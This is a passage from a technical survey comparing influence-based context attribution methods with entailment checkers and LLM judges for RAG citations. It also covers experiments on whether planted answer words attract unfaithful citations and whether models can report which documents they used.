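|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | The model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
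| LLaMA 2 | The model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE's F1 is higher for both models, but largely because the models often cited nothing. Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation and LLaMA 2 left 62.4%. An uncited sentence counts as a failure, so even perfect citations in the rest would have given Zephyr a recall of only about 45%. Its actual recall of 24.3% suggests that roughly half of the sentences it did cite passed the test. For LLaMA 2, MIRAGE's citations were clearly less precise than the model's own. The result shows that measuring influence gives a higher F1 than relying on small models from 2023 that don't follow citation instructions well, but it is weaker evidence that influence scores agree with judgements of support.

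The figures are also far below the 83% on XOR-AttriQA, partly because the scoring differs. Agreement, unlike F1, gives credit for every irrelevant passage that a method leaves uncited, and XOR-AttriQA contains many of them. Even the best result on the stricter F1 measure means that TRUE accepted citations for fewer than half of Zephyr's sentences.

Agreement may be lower still for ordinary answers, where the prompt doesn't ask for citations. When Qi and colleagues used such a prompt, MIRAGE's F1 fell from 45.6 to 34.1 for Zephyr and from 27.6 to 20.6 for LLaMA 2. Asking for citations probably makes a model stay closer to the documents, which would make the documents more likely to support what it writes.

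### Finding the evidence in a long document

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether influence scores can find supporting sentences in much longer texts. It ran ContextCite with 256 removals on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of long documents where GPT-4o judges whether cited sentences support each statement. It compared ContextCite with LongCite-8B, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on examples of well-cited answers.

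| Task | ContextCite precision | ContextCite recall | ContextCite F1 | LongCite-8B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one document | 89.8 | 78.8 | 81.8 | 79.9 |
| Summaries of government reports | 93.5 | 69.1 | 78.8 | 84.5 |
| DuReader (several documents) | 89.1 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| Varied real-world requests | 83.1 | 63.5 | 64.7 | 66.6 |
| HotpotQA (facts from more than one document) | 60.8 | 46.5 | 49.2 | 64.1 |
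| Average | 83.3 | 63.9 | 68.9 | 73.8 |

These are good results for a method that does not check for support. ContextCite used Llama-3.1-8B, and prompting that model to write its own citations gave an average F1 of only 19.7. Even GPT-4o reached only 65.6 with prompting. On questions about a single document, ContextCite slightly outperformed the model trained to cite.

ContextCite's precision is well above its recall on every task, so the sentences it picks usually support the statement but often leave part of it unsupported. It does by far the worst on HotpotQA, where its F1 is about 15 points below LongCite-8B's. HotpotQA's questions are built like the one about the coup in Kinshasa, where a reader needs a connecting fact that may hardly affect the probability of the answer. Precision also drops on this task, and GPT-4o rejected around four in ten of the citations. The comparison with LongCite-8B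 isn't exact because the two systems use different models, but this doesn't affect ContextCite's own fall from 81.8 to 49.2.

Chuang and colleagues then used influence to improve LongCite-8B. For each statement *s*, the model proposed up to ten alternative sets of cited sentences, and they chose the set *E* with the highest value of

$$\log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid C \setminus E).$$

The value is high if the statement stays probable when the prompt contains only the cited sentences and becomes improbable when the prompt contains everything except those sentences. Choosing citations by this value raised the average F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer the chosen citations, and then choosing among its new proposals, raised it to 79.1. On HotpotQA, the combination raised F1 from 64.1 to 71.1. None of these steps used labels of support, so in this setting the more influential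 citations also gave better support.

The result depends on the starting model, however. LongCite-8B had already learned from examples of supporting citations, so it would rarely have proposed a sentence that merely shared a name with the statement. When Chuang and colleagues started instead from a Llama model that they had trained on ContextCite's output, the same procedure reached only 71.5. Influence seems to work better for choosing among plausible citations than for finding them.

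### Counting only the top sentence

Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD against the human-annotated evidence in three question-answering datasets. They counted a success if the highest-scoring sentence was one of the annotated sentences. Across four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, ARC-JSD was more accurate than ContextCite, MIRAGE and ALTI-Logit (which traces contributions through the model's layers), by about 10.7% on average.

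This test is much harder on some datasets than on others. Contexts from TyDi QA average 4.8 sentences, so even a random choice would often be right. Contexts from MuSiQue average 93.6 sentences, so a method that finds an annotated one has done well. But MuSiQue questions require several facts, so that sentence may be only part of the evidence.

For example, one MuSiQue question asks for the date of birth of the person who was part of Ratata. Qwen2-7B answered that Mauro Scocco, of the pop group Ratata, was born on 11 September 1962. The sentence that gives his date of birth scored 18.64, so this example counts as a complete success by the top-sentence measure. But the sentence that names him as Ratata's singer scored 0.11, about 170 times less, although the answer also states that he was in Ratata and a reader can't check that from the other sentence.

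ARC-JSD sometimes scores the connecting fact almost as high as the answer. Another question asks where the grocery company that owns Tom Thumb stores is based. The sentence stating that Albertsons is based in Boise, Idaho, scored 6.73, and the one stating that Tom Thumb is part of Albertsons scored 6.14. Counting only the top-scoring sentence would hide the difference between this result and the one for Ratata.

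Another limitation of annotated evidence is that the annotators marked sentences that support the dataset's reference answer, whereas human judges can assess support for the model's own answer. If a model gives a different answer, the marked sentences may not support it, but a method that finds them still gets credit. This probably made little difference here. When ARC-JSD found an annotated sentence, GPT-4.1 judged the model's answer correct in 98.9% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. But because the successes come almost entirely from correct answers, they provide hardly any evidence about passages the model misread.

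The scores may be unreliable even for correct answers, because Trinh and colleagues found that they change once a model has learned what the passages contain. The same attribution method could therefore do worse on a benchmark that is old enough to be in a newer model's training data, even if the questions and labels haven't changed.

### Influence and support in training data

The clearest comparison of the two properties concerns the documents a model learned from, not passages in its prompt. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured influence and support separately for the same documents. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and took 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. For each fact, they searched the training data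 for the ten most relevant passages in three ways:

- **BM25** is a standard search method that looks for passages with the same words as the query, giving more weight to rare words.
- **Gecko** represents texts as lists of numbers and looks for passages with a similar meaning.
- **TrackStar**, their own method, looks for influence. It compares how training on a passage would change the model's weights with how training on the fact itself would change them.

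To measure support, they used an entailment model to check how often at least one of the ten passages entailed the fact. They also calculated the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the top passage always entails the fact and 0.5 if the first passage that entails it is always in second place. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the fact rose.

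| Search method | Entailing passage in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Average rise in the fact's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11% |

The methods that were best at finding support were worst at finding influence, and vice versa. An experiment on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences gave the same result without using an entailment model, because the dataset lists which sentences state each fact. Training on the sentences that state a fact raised its probability by 0.52%, while training on the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%. TrackStar's choices included a supporting sentence for fewer than half of the facts.

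A passage that doesn't state a fact can help a model predict it more than one that does. Chang and colleagues report that, for facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, almost 40% of the passages TrackStar found entailed the fact, and another 40% had at least a partial match with one of the names in it. Over all the facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer. Such a passage may simply make the model more likely to write the answer, in the way that many texts about New York make "New York" a better guess for any question about a city.

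Other passages seem to support an educated guess. For the prediction that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model without information about a person may rely on associations between names and nationalities. For a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch likely but doesn't entail it. A few passages had no visible connection to the prediction. For the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. Some of the gap between influence and support is therefore error in TrackStar's estimates.

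The gap was much wider when the model was wrong. Among the passages that TrackStar found for 1,592 incorrect predictions, only 7.1% entailed the prediction. Some of the predictions they entailed were defensible, such as that Ricky Gervais works as an actor, when the expected answer was "comedian".

Influence and support agreed more closely as models improved. TrackStar ranked entailing passages higher for the 8-billion-parameter model than for models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, and higher late in training than early. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on passages that state the facts. But even in the largest model, which produced the Wikipedia results, sentences that state a fact raised that fact's probability much less than the passages TrackStar selected did.

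Training data is only an analogy for passages in a prompt, where the gap could be smaller. A training passage acts through a small change to the weights, mixed with the effects of hundreds of millions of other passages, whereas a model can attend directly to a passage in its prompt and copy from it. Chang and colleagues also added a passage to the training of a model that might already have learned the fact many times over, while context attribution removes a passage and keeps the weights fixed. Finally, a retriever has usually chosen the passages in a prompt because they match the question, so each one competes for a high score with a few relevant texts rather than with the whole web.

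The trend with model size may not carry over to passages in the prompt. A larger model learns more facts in training, which leaves less for a supporting passage to add. Within one family of models, Abbas and colleagues traced a larger share of values to memory as size increased, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. If that continues, supporting passages in the prompt will tend to have less influence as models grow, even while influence and support in the training data move closer together.

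## Are entailment checkers a sound yardstick?

MIRAGE's scores on ELI5 and ContextCite's on long documents both depend on what a model classified as support. If that model makes mistakes, part of the apparent gap between influence and support is measurement error.

An entailment checker takes the source as its premise and the statement as its hypothesis. Some checkers output only yes or no. Others output a score between 0 and 1, and the user has to choose a threshold above which a source counts as support.

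When a statement *s* has several citations, evaluators usually join the cited documents into one premise. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, write this as

$$r = \text{NLI}\big(\text{concat}(d_1, \dots, d_k),\ s\big),$$

where *r* is 1 if the joined documents entail the statement and 0 if they don't. Averaging *r* over the sentences of an answer gives its citation recall. For citation precision, the evaluator removes one document at a time and checks whether the others still entail the statement. If they do, the citation may be unnecessary. This resembles a leave-one-out score, except that it measures the effect on the checker's verdict and not on the answering model's probabilities.

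Suppose an answer states that there was a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 28 March 2004, and cites a report of the coup, a document that names Kinshasa as the capital, and one about Kinshasa's music. Together, the three documents entail the statement. Removing either of the first two breaks the entailment, but removing the third does not, so only the third citation is a candidate for deletion.

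The threshold for counting a claim as supported can matter more than the choice of checker. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five checkers on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a passage. At its default setting, AttrScore accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones. A DeBERTa-based NLI model accepted only 25% and rejected 97%. Yet their AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.90, so they were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones and differed mainly in their thresholds. On one set of AI-written answers to scientific questions, the share of citations counted as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker.

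### The alarm example

Qi and colleagues argue that entailment checkers can be worse than MIRAGE at telling whether a document supports a sentence. In their example, Zephyr 7B wrote that a security alarm's keypad code prevents false alarms, but the document says the code stops the siren once it has gone off. The checker TRUE reported entailment and Zephyr itself cited the document, while MIRAGE cited nothing.

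Qi and colleagues conclude that TRUE was misled by surface similarity. That is plausible, since "entering", "code" and "keypad" occur in both texts, but one verdict can't establish the cause. TRUE also accepted the document as support in the run where Zephyr wrote that a person can cancel the alarm. Qi and colleagues attribute this verdict to shared words too, although they agree with it. A better test would keep most of the document's words, change what the code does, and check whether the verdict changes. The "cancel" answer also mentions a response centre and a password, neither of which appears in the few sentences Qi and colleagues print from the document, so the full document may contain more that bears on the "prevent" answer.

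They also conclude that MIRAGE was correct, which is harder to accept. Their evidence is that the document doesn't support the sentence, but MIRAGE measures influence. Its calculation doesn't take into account the difference between "stop" and "prevent".

The document may have failed to support the sentence and failed to influence it for unrelated reasons. It didn't support the sentence because it describes what happens after the alarm goes off. It may have lacked influence because Zephyr wrote the sentence from memory, or because other parts of the answer depended more on the documents and raised the threshold. Qi and colleagues don't report removing the document to see whether the sentence became less probable, so the example doesn't show that MIRAGE was right even about influence.

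In one case from the same paper, shared words worked against MIRAGE. An answer about why airlines oversell flights begins by crediting a report from a website called Science ABC. Two retrieved documents have "Science ABC" in their titles, but only one contains the figures in the answer. TRUE accepted only that one, while MIRAGE cited both, because the other document's title also made the model more likely to write the name. Both methods may be right, since the other document probably influenced two words of the sentence but doesn't support the claim.

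On this kind of question, TRUE seems to wrongly accept documents less often than it wrongly rejects them. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 168 statements from answers to ELI5 questions. People had judged half of the statements to be supported, and the reported percentages imply that TRUE rejected about 30 of those 84 and accepted about 2 of the 84 unsupported ones. That would make it too strict, which would lower MIRAGE's scores on ELI5. But we can learn little about the alarm case from this result unless some of the unsupported statements closely resembled their sources.

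### How much do shared words matter?

Goo and colleagues separated easy cases from hard ones by counting shared words. They used 1,375 questions about research papers for which people had marked the passage supporting the answer. BM25, a word-matching search method, and the language model Gemma-4-26B each had to pick out that passage. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| Words shared by the answer and the marked passage | BM25 | Gemma-4-26B |
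|---|---|---|
| Most (top half of questions) | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Fewest (bottom half) | 0.494 | 0.635 |
| Fewest (bottom quarter) | 0.299 | 0.529 |

When the words overlap, a method that only counts shared words does as well as a language model. A benchmark made up of such questions therefore can't show whether a method recognises support or just repetition. Gemma could have reached the same answers using the meaning of the passages, so the tie doesn't prove that it was matching words. The test also involves finding a passage known to exist, which is easier than judging whether a given passage supports a claim.

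Passages that discuss the right subject but contradict the claim are hard to judge. In SciFact, the set of scientific claims, shared words barely distinguish these passages from supporting ones. The average overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words in the two texts) was 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for contradicting ones. AttrScore gave supporting passages an average score of 0.83 and contradicting ones 0.50, so it was responding to more than shared words.

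But 0.50 is still high compared with the average of 0.20 that AttrScore gave to passages that came from the right research paper but weren't the ones people had marked. A threshold that caught 90% of those passages caught only 37% of the 71 contradicted claims. Catching 90% of the contradicted claims required a threshold so strict that it flagged about 46% of all the citations in the AI-written answers. Goo and colleagues point out that these contradicted claims are close to a worst case. Ordinary bad citations probably fall between them and the unmarked passages.

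Influence methods are likely to select passages that are difficult for a checker to judge. The passage about Mary Okafor's lectures names both her and the observatory, as the answer does, and differs from a supporting passage in one verb. A checker's error rate on randomly chosen irrelevant passages is weak evidence of how it would handle that one.

Swapped names are another hard case. If the source reads "Apple released the iPhone in 2007" and the answer replaces "Apple" with "Samsung", nearly every word still matches. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a small checker that also explains its verdicts. They mention in passing an accuracy of 42% on entity substitutions and 78% on fabricated details, but they don't give the number of examples, so the figures only hint that swaps are harder. The checker also accepted that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the photoelectric "effect"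 when the source had the photoelectric "law". They count this as an error, though many careful readers would accept it too.

An influence score might catch some swaps that a checker misses. A source that mentions only Apple would do little to make "Samsung" more probable, so the score for that word should be low. The score for the whole sentence could still be high because of "2007". Influence scores also wouldn't help with the Larkhill example, where the claim is wrong even though the name is right.

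### Eight metrics on several datasets

A checker that works well on one kind of answer may fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, June 2026) compares eight automatic metrics. It separates two questions that other evaluations often mix: whether a passage is relevant to a sentence, and whether people judged that it supports the sentence. The table gives the AUROC of four of the metrics against human judgements of support. BERTScore compares texts token by token using a model's internal representations, and MiniCheck is a checker built to test statements against documents.

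| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | NLI model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.884 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (AI search engines) | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA (experts' questions) | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.791 |
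| VitaminC (short edited claims) | 0.619 | 0.596 | 0.811 | 0.810 |

The NLI model was the best of the eight metrics on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA, where simple word overlap did far better. None of the eight stayed near the top on all of the first four datasets. When the metric with the best average on three of them was applied to the fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.172 lower than that of the best metric for that dataset. With MiniCheck used throughout, the gap was 0.044.

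Long evidence may explain some of the NLI model's failure on LFQA, where the evidence averages 321 words, compared with 103 for AttributedQA. HAGRID also has long answers, but its evidence is short, and the model did best there. Length can't be the whole explanation, because on evidence of similar length the model's AUROC was 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA, and doubling its input limit made no difference on LFQA. Another NLI model, trained on fact-checking data, reached 0.720 on LFQA, so the failure doesn't extend to all NLI models.

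Word overlap scores 0.802 on LFQA, so, as on XOR-AttriQA, an influence method could do well there just because copied words raise its scores.

The metrics ranked differently when tested on relevance. Ding and colleagues took sentences from ASQA, a dataset of long answers, and mixed each sentence's own passages with five others that shared many words with the sentence. A measure of similarity in meaning ranked one of the sentence's own passages first 93.4% of the time, compared with 77.5% for word overlap and 58.5% for an NLI model. But the similarity measure was far from the best at predicting support on AttributedQA and VitaminC. A metric can therefore be good at finding passages on the right topic without reliably predicting whether they support the claim.

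### Evidence in several places

ASQA's sentences often combine facts from more than one passage, which probably explains the NLI model's poor result there. If no single passage entails the sentence, an NLI model has little basis for scoring one of the right passages above a distractor. The same would happen with the question about the coup in Kinshasa. The two documents together establish the answer, but a checker that receives them separately would likely reject both.

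Joining the documents removes this problem but produces a longer premise, which creates other problems. Goo and colleagues found that truncating the text increased the apparent share of unsupported citations severalfold. They instead slid a 600-character window along each passage and accepted the claim if any window supported it. This method finds support anywhere in a passage, but only if all of it fits into one window, so a claim that depends on two facts a page apart could still fail.

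An entailment checker may reject the coup report, despite its high score from an influence method, only because the report contains half of the evidence. Testing the report together with the other retrieved documents would show whether they contain the other half.

### Statements that depend on what came before

A checker can't judge the sentence "It establishes the concept of inertia" (an example from Xu and colleagues) until someone replaces "it" with what the word refers to.

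Other sentences are complete but aren't based directly on a document. Xu and colleagues' annotators traced 87.0% of statements to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to the rest of the answer, 3.1% to the model's own knowledge and 0.6% to the user's question. In one of their examples, an answer concludes that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories, which follows from figures earlier in the answer. A checker that compares this sentence with the cited documents may reject it even though the reasoning is sound. An influence score may also be low, as with the age that a model worked out from a year of birth. Both methods would then indicate that the document contributed nothing, although the calculation started from it.

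More context doesn't always help a checker. When Li, Yue and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and the full answer along with the claim and its evidence, its verdicts did not improve. The model sometimes rejected evidence that supported the claim because the claim didn't quite answer the question.

Human labels can suffer from missing context too. In AttributionBench, the annotators had often seen a whole web page while the model received only an extract, and Li, Yue and colleagues trace 26.8% of GPT-3.5's errors to such differences. One of their examples is the claim that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. The extract states that by 2026 Ireland will not have been in the finals since a campaign 24 years earlier. A reader who understands which finals are meant can subtract 24 from 2026 to get 2002, much as Rashkin and colleagues' reader worked out George Harrison's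 age. The annotators' label was therefore reasonable and GPT-3.5 was wrong, although Li, Yue and colleagues argue that nobody could conclude from this extract that the claim is supported.

### Language models as judges

In 2024, the best language models were not clearly better than specialised checkers at judging whether a source supports a claim. On AttributionBench's four main datasets, GPT-4 averaged 73.3% on macro-F1, a score that weights both verdicts equally, while the specialised checker TRUE averaged 72.2%. GPT-3.5 reached about 78% after fine-tuning on 13,000 examples. Two-thirds of 321 errors it made without fine-tuning came from overlooking details or drawing the wrong inference. For example, it treated a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime" as a traitor.

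By 2025, evaluators were asking language models for finer judgements. Xu and colleagues had people rate citations from 1 to 5 and compared automatic scores with the ratings. For single statements, the correlation was 0.41 for recall from a T5-based NLI model, 0.61 for a version of recall that used GPT-4o, and 0.73 for their own method, in which GPT-4o first lists the changes a citation needs. The ratings also took account of redundant citations and unreliable sources, so the NLI model's low correlation isn't purely a failure to recognise support. For example, a science-fiction script can entail a statement about inertia and still be a poor source to cite.

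In 2026, Ding and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. Its AUROC was 0.918 on AttributedQA, 0.878 on LFQA, 0.794 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.731 on ExpertQA. Its performance didn't collapse on LFQA as the NLI model's did, and it did much better than any of the eight metrics on ExpertQA, but BERTScore did better on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch. It also cost about 100 times as much, and 72 of the 480 sampled items produced no usable score.

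These figures probably understate what the model can do. The prompt required a number with no explanation and included only the first 1,500 characters of the evidence, less than the average length in LFQA.

In a separate test on 160 items, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). Ding and colleagues warn that agreement between models doesn't make them right, because they may make the same mistakes. But the items come from AttributionBench, where some labels rest on text the models never received, so the labels may account for part of the models' disagreement with them. To find out how much, people would have to judge the disputed items again using only the evidence the models had.

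### When does a disagreement count against either method?

An influence score is wrong if it misdescribes how the model's probabilities change when someone removes or changes the source, while a checker is wrong if a careful reader of the source and the complete statement would reach the opposite verdict. Each can therefore be tested without the other. In the alarm example, reading the document is enough to check TRUE's verdict, but checking MIRAGE's result would require running Zephyr again without the document.

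If both methods pass their own tests, their disagreement reflects a property of the answer, as in the Larkhill and *Middlemarch* examples, and is not evidence against either method.

Nobody can read every source in a large evaluation, but a labelled sample makes it possible to correct for the checker's mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction *t* of supporting citations and a fraction *f* of unsupportive ones. If it accepts a fraction *a* of a method's citations overall, the share that really give support is

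$$\pi = \frac{a - f}{t - f}.$$

TRUE's results on the ELI5 statements give *t* = 0.64 and *f* = 0.02. If it accepted a hypothetical 52% of an influence method's citations, about 80% of all the method's citations would actually support their statements, and most of TRUE's rejections would be wrong.

The correction is accurate only if the two rates are. If *f* were 0.30 because the cited passages shared names and numbers with the answer, the same 52% would mean that about 65% gave support. The labelled sample should therefore consist of passages that the influence method selected for the kind of answers under study.

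## Does planting the answer's words in another passage attract a citation?

Instead of computing attribution scores, many systems ask the model to write its own citations, usually a number in brackets after each sentence. The experiments described here test these citations, so their percentages don't apply to leave-one-out, ContextCite or any other computed score. The experiments are still relevant to the Larkhill problem, because an experimenter can copy the answer's words into a passage that doesn't support the answer and see whether the repeated words are enough to make the model start citing it.

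### The planting experiment

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the paper with the Berlin example, tested Command R+. This is a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They used 1,444 questions from Natural Questions and gave the model five short Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

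1. The model answers a question and cites documents for particular phrases in its answer. Half of these phrases are no longer than about four tokens.
2. The experimenters take one cited phrase and append it to a different document.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered document in its prompt.
4. If the phrase turns up in the new answer, the experimenters check whether the model cites the altered document for it.

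Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two documents. The experimenters then added his name to the end of an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, where a sentence from the speech was cut off. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon article as well as the two original documents.

| Document that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase found in the new answer | Altered document cited | Share of matched cases |
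|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (retrieved for another question) | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for another part of the answer | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The matching step is needed because any change to the prompt can change the answer. If the second answer doesn't contain "Carl Weathers", the model can't cite anything for that phrase. Wallat and colleagues therefore dropped these cases, which made up 30 to 37% of the tests. As a share of all tests, the results would be 9%, 39% and 35%.

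They summarise the findings by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is easy to misread as a general rate. The 57% is the share of altered documents that were cited, and retrieved documents don't normally have a piece of the answer added to the end. It is also the highest of three results, from one model and one dataset, and it covers only documents the model had already judged relevant. Adding the missing name to such a document may bring it close to supporting the answer. Command R+ also cites an average of about three documents per phrase, so it can add a citation without dropping another.

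### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), using a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so an altered passage could gain a citation only if another passage lost it. From each sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most letters.

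When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

Their main addition is a control, which is the same prompt without the planted words. The effect of planting is the difference between the two citation rates:

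$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control}).$$

For a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, the control rate is necessarily zero. Deleting the four words restores the original prompt, and the model repeats its original answer because it always chooses its most probable next token. For random passages, the rate had to be measured because the passage wasn't in the original prompt. Across all models and datasets, models cited the random passage without planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

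The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model cited all of these passages before planting and 79 to 90% of them afterward, counting a citation anywhere in the new answer, so the rate fell. Without the control, the second figure would look like a huge effect. This problem doesn't undermine the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported for similar documents, because they counted only citations for the planted phrase. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the matching sentence, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

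They also stopped requiring the planted phrase to reappear, because the four words came back in 60 to 74% of answers even with nothing planted, as the model repeated itself. Instead, they found the sentence in the new answer that shared the most words with the original and scored every case.

| Dataset | Effect on retrieved but uncited passages | Effect on random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 points | 10.8 points |
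| QAMPARI | 9.1 points | 4.4 points |
| HAGRID | 14.8 points | 7.6 points |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |

Khan and Bhuyan describe this as roughly one citation in seven on the three Wikipedia datasets. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the three together give 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. These figures measure how often planted words drew a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The rate is much lower on RAGTruth, which uses web pages and has longer answers, but four datasets aren't enough to tell which of these differences explains it.

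On Natural Questions, the result for random passages is close to the 12% for Command R+, but the result for retrieved passages is far from the 57%. Much of this gap may be because Qwen was limited to one citation per sentence, whereas Command R+ could cite the altered document as well as the original ones. The two studies also selected their uncited passages differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the citation format.

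Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning that rewards final answers that pass an automatic correctness check. On Natural Questions, planting attracted a citation in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of cases, against 14.0% for the original model. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ clearly from the original model on any dataset. R-Search was slightly worse on all four, but the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%).

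This would be expected if a model learns only what the reward measures, since the reward doesn't penalize wrong citations. But the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, which is half the original rate on Natural Questions, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents normally run their own searches over several rounds, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model.

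### How a model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss studied the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find what triggers a citation. They gave it a document with each simple question, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. The document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda in one run and a similar fact about something else in the other. Once the model has written "Kampala", it either opens a bracket to begin a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop.

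They then used activation patching, which copies some of the model's internal values from one run into the other. For each patch, they measured the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop, as a difference *L* between the two logits, and calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}{L_{\text{relevant}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}.$$

The score is 0 if the patch has no effect on the run with the irrelevant document and 1 if it fully restores the preference for citing.

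The word "Uganda" in the question was especially important. The question is identical in both runs, but swapping the model's internal values at that word was enough to restore or prevent the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model marks the name as one that also occurs in the document. The decision to cite then depends on many components together. Disrupting one particular attention head removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, while restoring a single head typically brought back only 10 to 30%.

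The internal values at the answer, "Kampala", weren't among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss take this as a sign that the model can compute the answer and whether to cite in parallel. In further support of this, strengthening the relevant components by a factor of 1.2 produced more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the accuracy of the answers. Weakening a stricter selection of components removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

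Their conclusion that the model relies on shallow matching of names is less secure. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so matching "Uganda" in both texts was enough to do the task. A document about Uganda's coffee exports would be a harder test, because it shares the name but doesn't give the capital. They also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. They identified the components in one model, with one document at a time.

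Matching of this kind would help explain the planting results. In both planting studies, the planted words had more effect in retrieved passages, which tend to share names with the question, than in random ones, which don't. The cartoon summary mentioned Batman and the Joker before Heath Ledger's name was planted in it.

### Asking the model what it used

Readers can't tell from a citation whether it is meant to report influence or support, so some researchers have asked models about influence directly. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave Llama-3.1-70B contested yes-or-no questions with about nine documents each, some on each side. For 200 questions, Naphade asked the model to name the document whose removal would change its decision the most, then removed each document in turn and measured the change in the probability of "Yes". The model named the right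 document for 26% of the questions.

Guessing would succeed about 11% of the time, so the model did better than chance but was still usually wrong. However, the most influential document may have been an unstable target. Naphade reports that supplying all the documents shifted this model's probability of "Yes" by less than one percentage point on average. If single documents also had tiny effects, the most influential one may often have had barely more influence than the next.

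Two studies from October 2026 addressed simpler questions. In *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then had to label the answer as coming from the context or from their own knowledge. They chose context when the document was "The capital of France is Paris" and knowledge when it was an unrelated sentence, although their answer was the same in both cases.

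Afendulev and colleagues tested whether a model produces such a report by looking at the document again. They edited the key-value cache, the stored internal values that later tokens can draw on. First they removed or replaced the document's part of the cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source, and none of the reports changed. Then they left the document's part alone and replaced the stored values for the question and answer with those from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document. Every report matched the other run.

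The reports therefore depend on something the model stored while answering, which is more promising than a guess made afterwards but doesn't make them accurate reports of influence. The models could already name Paris as the capital of France without the document, so "context" may mean only that the document contained the answer. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the stored values record that evidence was available, that the model used it, or both. They also kept only the runs in which the models had initially given the expected report, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the reports are right.

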